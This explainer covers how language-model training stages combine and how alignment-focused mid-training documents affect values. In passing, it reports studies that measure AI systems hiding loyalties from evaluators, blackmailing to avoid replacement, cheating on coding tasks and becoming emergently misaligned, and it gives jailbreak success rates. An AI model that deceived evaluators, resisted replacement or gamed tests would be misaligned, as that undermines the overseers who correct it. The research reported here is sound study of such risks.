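# Staged Training and Multi-Teacher Distillation of Language Models

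## Training stages and the sources behind them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of one) that could come next. Developers train it in stages, each a training run with its own data and objective. The training signal for a stage may come from people who write web pages, paid demonstrators, raters, a program that checks answers, a written constitution, or another model acting as teacher. Since early 2026, many developers have also trained several specialist models separately and then trained one student model on all of them. Training on later sources may add to, preserve or weaken what the model learned from earlier ones, and the evidence differs between capabilities (what a model can do) and values (how it behaves when it has a choice).

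### What a stage changes and what it passes on

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that turn an input text into probabilities. Training adjusts them in small steps. In pre-training, each step takes a batch of text, measures how little probability the model gave to the tokens that in fact came next, and moves the weights so that those tokens become more likely. The quantity to minimise is the average over the text of

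$$-\log p_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_{t+1}$ for the token that came next. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually keeps this formula and counts only the tokens of the assistant's response. Reinforcement learning has no target text. The model writes responses, a person or program scores them, and the step makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

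Each stage generally starts from only the weights that the previous stage produced. The earlier documents and ratings are not carried over, so the new stage has no separate copy of what the model learned from them, and further training changes the same weights that store it. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of the small open model OLMo 2 1B, describes the full sequence. Mid-training started from the end of pre-training, SFT from the end of mid-training, and preference training from the SFT model, followed by two successive rounds of reinforcement learning. As a small exception, mid-training also inherited the optimizer state, the running averages that training software keeps about recent steps.

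Developers sometimes deliberately start a later training stage from an earlier version of the model. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, went through two stages and then generated about 600,000 reasoning examples for a third. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that the third stage started again from the base model (the model as pre-training left it), so the first two stages influenced the final model only through generated text.

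### A typical pipeline and its sources

Pre-training uses most of the data. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes pre-training MiMo-V2-Flash on 27 trillion tokens of web pages, books, papers, code and mathematics. The first 22 trillion were general text. The next 4 trillion, used for mid-training, included more code and about 5% synthetic reasoning data. The last trillion extended the length of text the model can handle from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. The fully documented *Olmo 3* (2025) has the same three steps at a smaller scale, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens in the first, 100 billion in the second, and 50 or 100 billion in the third, depending on model size. Post-training uses far less data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the open model SmolLM3 was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens before post-training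 and 37.5 billion unique tokens during it, about 1/300 as many.

Some developers also add synthetic documents to mid-training that describe how the model should behave. The source is whoever wrote the description, which is often a constitution, and the model learns from these documents by ordinary next-token prediction.

Post-training then uses data from people. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors. The contractors' demonstrations, on about 13,000 prompts, were used for the SFT stage. Their rankings of model outputs, on 33,000 prompts, were used to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which response a rater would prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trained the model to produce responses that the reward model scored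 highly, with a penalty for drifting from the SFT model. This stage used 31,000 prompts without human labels. Ouyang and colleagues note that the result reflects the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the same kind of comparison without a reward model, and constitutional methods use a model that follows written principles to judge responses.

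In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the source is a checker. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a mathematics answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the reference and 0 otherwise, and code had to pass tests.

The name of a training stage doesn't reliably show where its data came from. DeepSeek-AI trained its "helpfulness" reward model on 66,000 comparisons judged by an earlier DeepSeek model, with no human raters. Xiaomi's SFT responses came from its own specialised checkpoints. Pre-training data can include model output too. DeepSeek-AI noticed that some of its web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

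### KL divergence, and whose text the model trains on

Both the penalty in RLHF and the objective in distillation (training a student on a teacher's outputs or probabilities) need a measure of how far one model's probabilities lie from another's. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same options,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P(i)\,\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}.$$

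It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The order of the two matters because it weights each option by its probability under $P$.

A student trained to minimise forward KL divergence, which puts the teacher first, has to cover everything the teacher might produce. Reverse KL puts the student first, and lets the student concentrate on one kind of output the teacher produces and drop the rest. Suppose a teacher gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each, and a student gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The reverse KL is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)\approx 0.37$, and the forward KL is about 0.51. If the student's probability for "no" falls to 0.01, reverse KL rises only to 0.64, while forward KL rises to 1.61. As that probability approaches zero, forward KL grows without limit, but reverse KL never exceeds $\ln 2\approx 0.69$.

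The other distinction is where the training text comes from. Training is on-policy when the model learns from text it has just generated, and off-policy when the text comes from elsewhere. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes the tradeoff between them. SFT is off-policy and gives feedback on every token, but it trains the student in situations that the teacher tends to reach. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has to continue from text unlike anything it trained on, and its errors compound. Reinforcement learning is on-policy but gives very little feedback, because the student learns that its answer was wrong but not which step went wrong. On-policy distillation combines the two: the student generates the text, and the teacher's probabilities provide feedback on every token.

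Some data are only partly on-policy. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) built its DPO pairs by comparing its SFT model's own completions with outputs from other models. The SFT model's completions are on-policy when the DPO run starts and become less so with each training step.

### How recipes changed, 2022 to 2026

InstructGPT's three steps were the standard when ChatGPT was released, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still teaches them as the first canonical recipe. By 2024 the usual open recipe was SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, and Tülu 3 is the standard example. In 2025 DeepSeek-R1 made reinforcement learning the main part of training and alternated it with fine-tuning. Its four stages were SFT on a few thousand examples, reinforcement learning for reasoning, SFT again, and a final round of reinforcement learning that mixed answer checks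 with preference rewards.

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* describes a "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes others worse. To address this, Xiaomi trained a separate teacher for each domain and had one student learn from all of them. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace the method from MiMo-V2-Flash to DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, each with ten or more teachers. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists, and in November the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described two, one for agentic tasks and one for alignment. In *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), every specialist starts as a copy of the student's own checkpoint. Lambert and Timbers list Kimi K2.5 and MAI-Thinking-1 among the 2026 models built without the method.

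The change affects how sources interact. In sequential training, each stage updates weights already shaped by the earlier stages. Specialists train in parallel from the same starting model, and what they learn is combined only in the student.

### Four outcomes, and how to tell them apart

Take two sources, A and B, and one test for what each teaches. The sources *compound* if a model trained on both beats the models trained on either alone. They *coexist* if it matches the A-only model on A's test and the B-only model on B's. They *dilute* each other if both lessons survive but weaker, and B *overwrites* A if the score on A's test falls back to that of a model that never met A. Invented scores make the pattern plain:

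| Training | Test of A | Test of B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source | 20 | 20 |
| A alone | 80 | 20 |
| B alone | 20 | 80 |
| Both, compounding | 90 | 90 |
| Both, coexisting | 80 | 80 |
| Both, diluting | 55 | 60 |
| Both, B overwriting A | 20 | 80 |

The first three rows are controls needed to interpret the last four. Suppose the final model scores 55 on A's test. This shows dilution if a model trained with A alone scored 80, and coexistence if that model scored 55. If a model trained without A also scores 55, either B overwrote what the final model learned from A, or the model learned nothing from A in the first place.

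With all four arms in hand, a researcher can compute the interaction, the difference A makes when B is present minus the difference it makes when B is absent:

$$I=(S_{AB}-S_B)-(S_A-S_0),$$

where $S$ is the score on one test and $S_0$ that of the model with neither source. On A's test the four outcomes give +10, 0, −25 and −60. There is a catch when both sources help on the same test. The pair can then beat each source alone and still have a negative interaction, because the gains overlap, so "better than either" and "more than the sum" are separate findings.

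Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, ran controls of this kind on small models and synthetic arithmetic problems. Reinforcement learning failed to transfer skills to a new type of story problem when the simplest examples of that type made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data. With 1%, it succeeded even on the hardest problems. This looks like compounding, because the later stage depends on a little earlier exposure. They also found that mid-training plus reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems at equal compute. Equal compute matters because the combination might otherwise win simply by training for longer.

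Controls can also show that a source contributed nothing. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) trained models on documents about a seven-rule charter for dispatching trading ships, and trained control models on unrelated documents. Both groups were then fine-tuned on examples that demonstrated five of the rules. Both followed those five completely, so a model's perfect score on them could not show whether the documents mattered. On the two rules that the examples left out, the charter documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the larger model.

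Control arms are expensive at full scale, and the usual substitute is a score after every stage. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017) formalised this as a table in which $R_{i,j}$ is the score on task $j$ after training on task $i$. Backward transfer, the effect of later training on earlier tasks, is then

$$\mathrm{BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i}-R_{i,i}\right)$$

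for $T$ tasks, and a negative value means forgetting. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues published scores of this sort for their largest Tülu 3 model. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, it had 63.4 after SFT, 59.9 after DPO and 67.3 after RLVR. The final number gives no hint that the preference stage cost 3.5 points.

Such comparisons only make sense when the later checkpoint was trained from the earlier one's weights. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 77.9% on the AIME mathematics competition for R1-Zero and 59.0% for the first checkpoint of R1. The two models were trained separately from the same base model, and R1-Zero supplied some of R1's training data but none of its weights, so the lower score does not show forgetting.

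Averages bring their own trouble. A model that answers 70 of 100 questions before a stage and 70 after it may have lost twenty facts and gained twenty others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count question by question, with answers that go from right to wrong as forgetting and the reverse as gains. They also subtract what guessing would produce. On questions with $k$ options, and accuracies $a$ before and $a'$ after, the expected share of accidental losses is

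$$\frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-a').$$

A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions before and after a training stage will seem to forget about a quarter of them, because it will guess right the first time and wrong the second. Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 pairs of models from before and after a stage. They found that instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, worst in culture and general knowledge, along with clear gains in mathematics.

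Even when a model's score on an old task really drops, the model may not have lost the underlying knowledge. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), the score on an old task fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 steps of training on a new one, but brief retraining on half of the old task's data restored it. If the knowledge had gone, retraining on one half could not have restored the other. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained only on new facts. Recall of one set of old facts collapsed, partly recovered although none of those facts reappeared, and then slowly declined. A single measurement from that run could suggest that the old facts were overwritten or that they were mostly intact, depending on the step at which someone took it.

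The choice of test matters just as much for values. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned a charter-trained model on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit lowered that figure to 13%. In chat, the two versions showed about equal knowledge of the charter and stated about the same preference for rules over profit, so someone who tested them only in chat would have concluded that the earlier training was intact.

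## Pre-training and how long its influence on values lasts

Pre-training gives a model nearly all of its knowledge, along with many characters it can imitate. Developers usually work on a model's values later, in post-training. Several groups have recently tried to influence values earlier by including text in the pre-training or mid-training data about how an AI does or should behave. Their results differ on how much of the effect remains after the later stages.

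### What the next-token loss rewards

The loss on a single token is 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave 1%. Averaged over text from a distribution $P$, the loss splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[-\log p_\theta(x)\right]=H(P)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

$H(P)$ is the entropy of the text, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. Training cannot change it, so all the improvement comes from reducing the other term, the forward KL divergence from the text to the model. Like a student trained on forward KL, a pre-trained model therefore has to cover everything in its corpus, including scam emails and comment-section insults as well as textbooks. The loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the text, not on whether the text is true or decent.

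Predicting text well also takes skill. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. A model can only give the right digits a high probability if it has learned some way to multiply. Similarly, learning the rules of chess helps a model predict records of games, and keeping track of what each character wants helps it predict stories. In one of the paper's examples, a man's former colleague asks him to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. An Anthropic base model continued the story by having him write a lukewarm reference.

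### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic build a theory of AI assistants on this. During pre-training, a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, including real and fictional people and AI systems. Post-training then refines one persona, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes in a conversation with a user. The Assistant's traits largely determine how the finished product behaves, and many of them come from characters in the pre-training text.

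According to the theory, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. This amounts to Bayes' rule. If $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the response in the training data and $c$ a candidate character, then

$$P(c\mid x,y)\propto P(c\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,c).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives 1% weight to a malicious Assistant and 99% to a well-meaning one. The malicious one puts a security hole in its code half the time, and the well-meaning one does so by accident 1% of the time. A single training example with an unrequested security hole then raises the malicious character's weight from 1% to about 34%. If the prompt had asked for insecure code, both characters would have been equally likely to write it, and the weight would have stayed at 1%. Gradient descent doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but the example matches two known results. Training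 a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people (emergent misalignment), and adding a request for insecure code to the same training prompts largely prevents this (inoculation prompting).

Marks and colleagues also cite a study of GPT-4o's internals that found a feature controlling emergent misalignment. The same feature was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents. In a more directly relevant experiment they cite, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. These descriptions were enough to make the model answer in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although it had never been shown an example of Pangolin doing so.

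Other evidence fits the theory less well. Assistants make mistakes that a person would not, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and strings of near-gibberish can make them comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is simulating the Assistant badly in these cases. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any behaviour unlike a person's can be explained as poor simulation. They point out that features carried over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would skew the evidence in the theory's favour. They are unsure how complete the account is, and leave open the possibility that the network has goals of its own beyond those of the Assistant it simulates.

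The theory makes the testable prediction that changing how the training text portrays AI should change the assistant. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend adding portrayals of admirable AI systems.

### Mid-training

Adding such text during mid-training takes the least compute, because a developer can start from an existing base model. Mid-training uses the same next-token loss as pre-training but different documents. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists the usual changes: fewer low-quality pages, more knowledge-dense text, longer documents, and a falling learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) treats the stage as a step between web text and fine-tuning data. It scores a mid-training mixture by how much closer the mixture's token frequencies are to those of the fine-tuning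 data than web text's are.

Pre-training ends with a very small learning rate, and *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that mid-training needs a larger one to learn the new data. Too large a rate damages general abilities, even when the mixture includes replay, meaning data from the earlier stage. With 20% replay, one model stayed within 1.2 points of its starting scores on every group of general benchmarks over 65 billion tokens of mid-training. Raising replay to 40% brought no clear benefit. Developers tend to introduce their best data as the learning rate falls, but *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) notes that the popularity of this pairing doesn't show that it is the best one.

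### Documents about how AI systems behave

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of whether text about AI shapes a model's values. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of mid-training. The baseline used the data unchanged. For the second model, a keyword filter removed most text about AI, which was about 9% of the pre-training documents. The other two used the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens in both stages. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving badly. The synthetic documents included news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and science fiction.

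The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each giving a scenario with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one, an AI is designing its successor. It can make the successor share the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the AI's own values while hiding this from evaluators. Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles about AI safety, and each of these had roughly 2,800 matching synthetic documents of each kind, describing an AI in a similar situation. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

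All the models then went through identical SFT and DPO. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. For the last column, the system prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Pre-training and mid-training data | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After SFT and DPO, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered (baseline) | 45 | 40 | 34 |
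| Text about AI filtered out | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Alignment documents throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Alignment documents in mid-training only | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| Misalignment documents throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Misalignment documents in mid-training only | 67 | 60 | 42 |

The alignment documents had a large and lasting effect. After identical post-training, the model trained on them throughout chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing bad ones.

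It would be too strong to call this compounding, though, because post-training lowered the baseline's rate by 11 points but didn't change the rate of the model already trained on the alignment documents. The interaction between the two sources is therefore about −11 points, because the documents made a difference of 36 points before post-training and 25 after it. This estimate is approximate because the prompts for base models and chat models differed. Without a system prompt, the rate of the model with alignment documents rose during post-training, from 9% to 13%. Tice and colleagues think the cause is the post-training data, which taught the model to refuse toxic or dangerous requests and had little to do with deception or power-seeking, the subjects of the test.

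The strangest result is in the fifth row, where the model with misalignment documents throughout ended at 21%, well below the baseline, despite being the worst of the four main models before post-training. Tice and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a model exposed to more toxic text early on can be easier to correct later, perhaps because it represents the bad behaviour more clearly. That can't be the whole explanation. When the misalignment documents came only in mid-training, the model ended at 42%, worse than the baseline. The model that had them throughout also became more aligned early in mid-training, while it was still receiving misalignment documents at the same rate. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this.

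Misalignment rates stayed roughly the same after training on a further 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises, with no sign of the rebound towards pre-trained behaviour that the theory of elasticity predicts. But fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice produced emergent misalignment in all four main models, and the alignment documents gave no meaningful protection.

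There are reasons to be careful with the headline figures. The documents describe the same kinds of situation as the test, and even the textbook questions are of the same type. The benefit was far smaller when the team instead used public-domain novels rewritten to include a kindly AI companion. The baseline was also weak. OLMo 2 7B, an open model of about the same size trained without any of these documents, made misaligned choices 8% of the time with the same system prompt. Its training differed in many other ways, but its result shows that a model can reach a low rate without the documents. Each training run cost about $35,000, so the team trained only one model per condition. The documents also lowered average scores on capability benchmarks by 2 to 4 points.

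### Reflections from the first token

In Tice and colleagues' work, inserting alignment documents late worked nearly as well as inserting them throughout. Adding a billion tokens at the end, half of them from alignment documents, brought the rate after post-training to 9%, the same as for the model that had ten times as many of these documents from the start. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, August 2026) came to the opposite conclusion.

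Their method adds short reflections to existing documents. They took the most harmful documents in a 500-billion-token corpus and an equal amount of harmless text, together about 10% of all documents. For each document, another model wrote a first-person reflection judging the preceding text against a written constitution. A marker token introduces every reflection, and the same token later opens the assistant's turn in a chat. The reflections average 53 tokens and make up 0.55% of the training text. The idea is that one character with consistent values appears throughout pre-training, and post-training can then attach the assistant to that character.

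To isolate the effect of timing, Minder and colleagues compared a model trained on the reflections throughout pre-training with one trained on them only in mid-training. The second model was trained on the annotated documents a second time, with the loss computed only on the reflections, so both models learned from the same tokens. A third model had the reflections at both points, and two baselines had none. They ran the comparison with 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, and again with 3-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens. Every model then had the same SFT on 300,000 single-turn conversations.

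On moral dilemmas that the training never targeted, the early model chose the risky option less often than the late one, by about 4 percentage points at the smaller scale and 19 at the larger. On the harder part of a test of the constitution, the gap between them grew from about 7 points at the smaller scale to 14 at the larger. At the larger scale, the late model did no better on the dilemmas than a model with no reflections. The early models ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest. By contrast, reflections in mid-training alone were enough for resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

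The larger run had both more parameters and more data, so either could have caused the growth from 4 to 19 points. Two data points are also very few for extrapolating to frontier models.

The early advantage depends heavily on the fine-tuning data. The standard SFT responses came from the same generator as the reflections and contained reflections in the same style. When Minder and colleagues used the original answers to the same prompts instead, most of the early model's extra benefit on the dilemmas disappeared. They call this necessary match between the reflections and the SFT responses "persona binding". Pre-training still had some effect of its own. After they removed every SFT example that cited particular articles of the constitution, the early model still cited those articles at 21% of its usual rate, while a model without reflections never cited them. Changing the share of safety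 examples in SFT from 0% to 60% made little difference to the scores on values.

Further training on 60,000 examples of chemistry text made every model do worse on the dilemmas and the constitution, although the early models kept their lead. Jailbreak resistance fell more. The success rate of one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the original fine-tuning set, equal to 5% of the number of chemistry examples, brought the rate back to about 2% for all the models and reversed most of the loss on values.

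Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, used a simpler kind of reflection, and their results help explain why filtering did less than adding examples. They inserted a one-word verdict, safe or unsafe, after about every hundred words of pre-training text, and used the same format in SFT. In an artificial world of drugs and their effects, they removed every sentence that explained how to cause a harmful outcome, but the model could still work this out by reversing harmless statements about side effects. With this light filtering, an attack that wrote the opening of the model's response succeeded 31% of the time. Removing all mention of harmful outcomes stopped the attack but cut accuracy on ordinary questions from 73% to 54%. When the verdicts were added to the lightly filtered text, the attack succeeded 8% of the time and accuracy was 75%.

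### The same documents in a reasoning model

Neither Tice and colleagues nor Minder and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which is now a large part of training at the leading companies. A March 2026 experiment, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, partly fills that gap. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, after standard pre-training. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' alignment documents, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of misalignment documents. A third copy was trained on neither. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions.

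The researchers left out safety training because it could have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents. The three models had similar general capabilities at the end.

On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the model trained with alignment documents scored best, as expected, followed by the model with neither kind of document and then the model with misalignment documents. The gaps were smaller than in the original work, and smaller still on the textbook questions. The scores of the model with alignment documents stayed level or dipped slightly during reinforcement learning.

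The researchers then gave the models seven chat tests, including compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, deception in real ChatGPT conversations, and willingness to blackmail someone to avoid replacement. The model trained on alignment documents and the one trained on misalignment documents scored about the same on five of the tests. The alignment model was less willing to blackmail, and the misalignment model did better on a benchmark about concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well on every chat test as the model trained on neither set of documents. In the agentic tests, which looked for secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding problems, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

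So whether the AI systems in the documents behaved well or badly mattered very little outside the original questions, but training on either kind of document may have helped a little in chat. OpenAI suggests that such documents make alignment failures more salient to the model, so that it learns good behaviour faster during reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues' work had a similar odd result, in which the model trained on more misalignment documents also finished ahead of the baseline. OpenAI's suggestion is still a guess, and it doesn't explain why misalignment documents used only in mid-training made Tice and colleagues' models worse.

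### What the three designs can and cannot show

| | Tice and colleagues | Minder and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9B parameters | 1.7B and 3B parameters | Similar to o4-mini |
| Added text | Documents on AI behaviour | First-person reflections on values | Documents on AI behaviour |
| When | Throughout, or late | Throughout, late, or both | Late |
| Later training | SFT and DPO | SFT on matching data | SFT and reinforcement learning for reasoning |
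| Test furthest from the added text | Two-option questions with no matching documents | Moral dilemmas | Agentic tasks |

Tice and colleagues have the clearest evidence that text about AI can change a model's values, because they trained otherwise similar models from scratch. Their models were too weak for agentic tests, so they can't show that the change extends to realistic behaviour. Minder and colleagues have the best evidence on timing, but they measured values from the probabilities that models gave to fixed options, and their result holds only with matching fine-tuning data. OpenAI's tests are by far the most realistic, but they can't show that documents introduced earlier would also fail. The models also never had ordinary safety training, so the tests can't show that such documents would add nothing to it.

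On Tice and colleagues' questions, the difference survived reinforcement learning, so OpenAI's results don't show that reinforcement learning generally erases what documents teach. How closely the test questions resemble the documents seems to matter more. This would also explain much of the disagreement about timing. Tice and colleagues found late documents effective on questions close to those documents. Minder and colleagues found late reflections useless on dilemmas far from the reflections, and OpenAI found late documents useless on most of its distant tests. Late text may teach a model what to do in the situations the text describes, while broader values may need earlier exposure. Only Minder and colleagues' larger run supports the claim about broader values, so it is far from settled.

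The kind of later training matters too. Baines and colleagues, whose trading-ship experiments tested mid-training on a charter, compared SFT with reinforcement learning on tasks where following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. Under SFT, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34% over a control model. Under reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8%. Models that did reason in writing sometimes showed that they still knew the rules by quoting the charter word for word, but then chose the profitable option anyway.

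The model's starting point may matter as well. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on about 2,500 documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, against 40% for a copy trained on question-and-answer pairs. After 2,500 examples of unrelated instruction tuning, the scores were 48% and 42%, and after 5,000 both were 52%. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that order explains the contrast with Tice and colleagues, who added their documents before the model became an assistant rather than after. The two studies also used vastly different amounts of text, so this remains a hypothesis.

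Mid-training can also change what a model learns from later training. Tice and colleagues' documents gave no protection from emergent misalignment, and in September members of the same group tried a more direct approach. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a new token and trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of documents about it. The documents explained that the token names a special mode in which AI systems may behave unsafely, and that they behave normally everywhere else. The team then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice, with a system prompt that put it in that mode.

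When tested without the token, the model gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but not trained on such documents. Average misalignment on other tests fell from 41% to 17%. The model still picked up harmless habits from the same data, such as answering in German. But the results did not carry over reliably to models of 30 and 550 billion parameters, and prompts similar to the fine-tuning ones brought back some of the bad behaviour. Ordinary inoculation prompting, which needs no mid-training, suppressed harmful advice better.

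## Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback

A base model continues text. Given a question, it may answer it or write four more questions, because quizzes and exam papers list questions one after another. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gets it to answer reliably, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then shifts it towards the answers people prefer. RLHF is also convenient for studying how sources combine, because an exact formula gives the result of an ideal run and can be used to work out the result of several in a row.

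### The SFT loss and who supplies the responses

An SFT example consists of a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$. The loss on it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model (the letter stands for "policy", the usual name for a model in reinforcement learning). Since only the response counts, a 300-token prompt with a 100-token response gives the model 100 predictions to learn from, and it learns to answer the user rather than to write the user's half of the conversation.

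Like pre-training, SFT minimises the forward KL divergence from the source of the text to the model. If seven in ten demonstrators answer a question with a joke, the ideal SFT model jokes 70% of the time. The loss does not favour the better answers in the training data.

OpenAI hired contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to write InstructGPT's demonstrations, choosing them with a screening test that covered recognising harmful text. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness to the user in the training data, but asked labellers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness when judging the finished models. Other developers have taken demonstration responses from the web, and many now take them from other models.

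### What SFT reliably adds

The clearest gains from SFT are in format and role. The model answers in the assistant's voice and stops when the answer is finished. This takes very little data. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 examples, none of which had more than one turn. The resulting model could hold a coherent conversation over several turns, and adding 30 example dialogues made it much better at this.

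SFT also gives reinforcement learning a starting point. Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model produces, so a model that never solves a problem learns nothing from it. The SFT model with the best scores is often not the best one to continue from. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters on mathematics, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning. In one set of Llama 3 8B models, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the final score. Training for eight passes over the SFT data instead of two gave better scores after SFT but worse ones after reinforcement learning. Training on only the shortest examples had a similar effect.

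Two other measurements predicted the final result better. One was the model's loss on reasoning examples it had not trained on, which rises when SFT has gone on too long. The other was how often at least one of many attempts at a problem succeeds. This second measurement makes sense as a predictor if reinforcement learning mostly turns occasional successes into reliable ones, because a model that gives the same answer every time has few occasional successes to reinforce.

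### Does SFT only bring out what pre-training put there?

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. To support this hypothesis, they fine-tuned a model on 1,000 examples: 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, 200 they wrote themselves, and 50 from an existing dataset. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers judged the model's response equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. The model also beat one of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

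This result was striking in 2023, but the test favored the hypothesis because crowd workers were choosing between responses to requests for things like advice and creative writing, where style matters a lot. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared the LIMA examples with 1,000 task-specific examples and found that the latter gave far better results on school mathematics and multi-step reasoning questions. If SFT taught only a conversational format, the choice of examples should have mattered much less.

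*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* argues that supporters and critics of the hypothesis were using different meanings of "knowledge". It replaces the word with a measurement, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score using the model's weights. The program can contain a prompt, a small set of training examples or a few changed parameters. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but any program that works gives an upper limit. The tasks tested were mathematics, translation and instruction following, and for some of them 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance.

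The paper presents this as support for the hypothesis, and in one sense it is, since 151 kilobytes is tiny next to the model. But getting the best available scores from a base model typically took programs of megabytes or gigabytes, while after post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same scores. So although pre-training made the abilities reachable, post-training greatly reduced the information needed to reach them.

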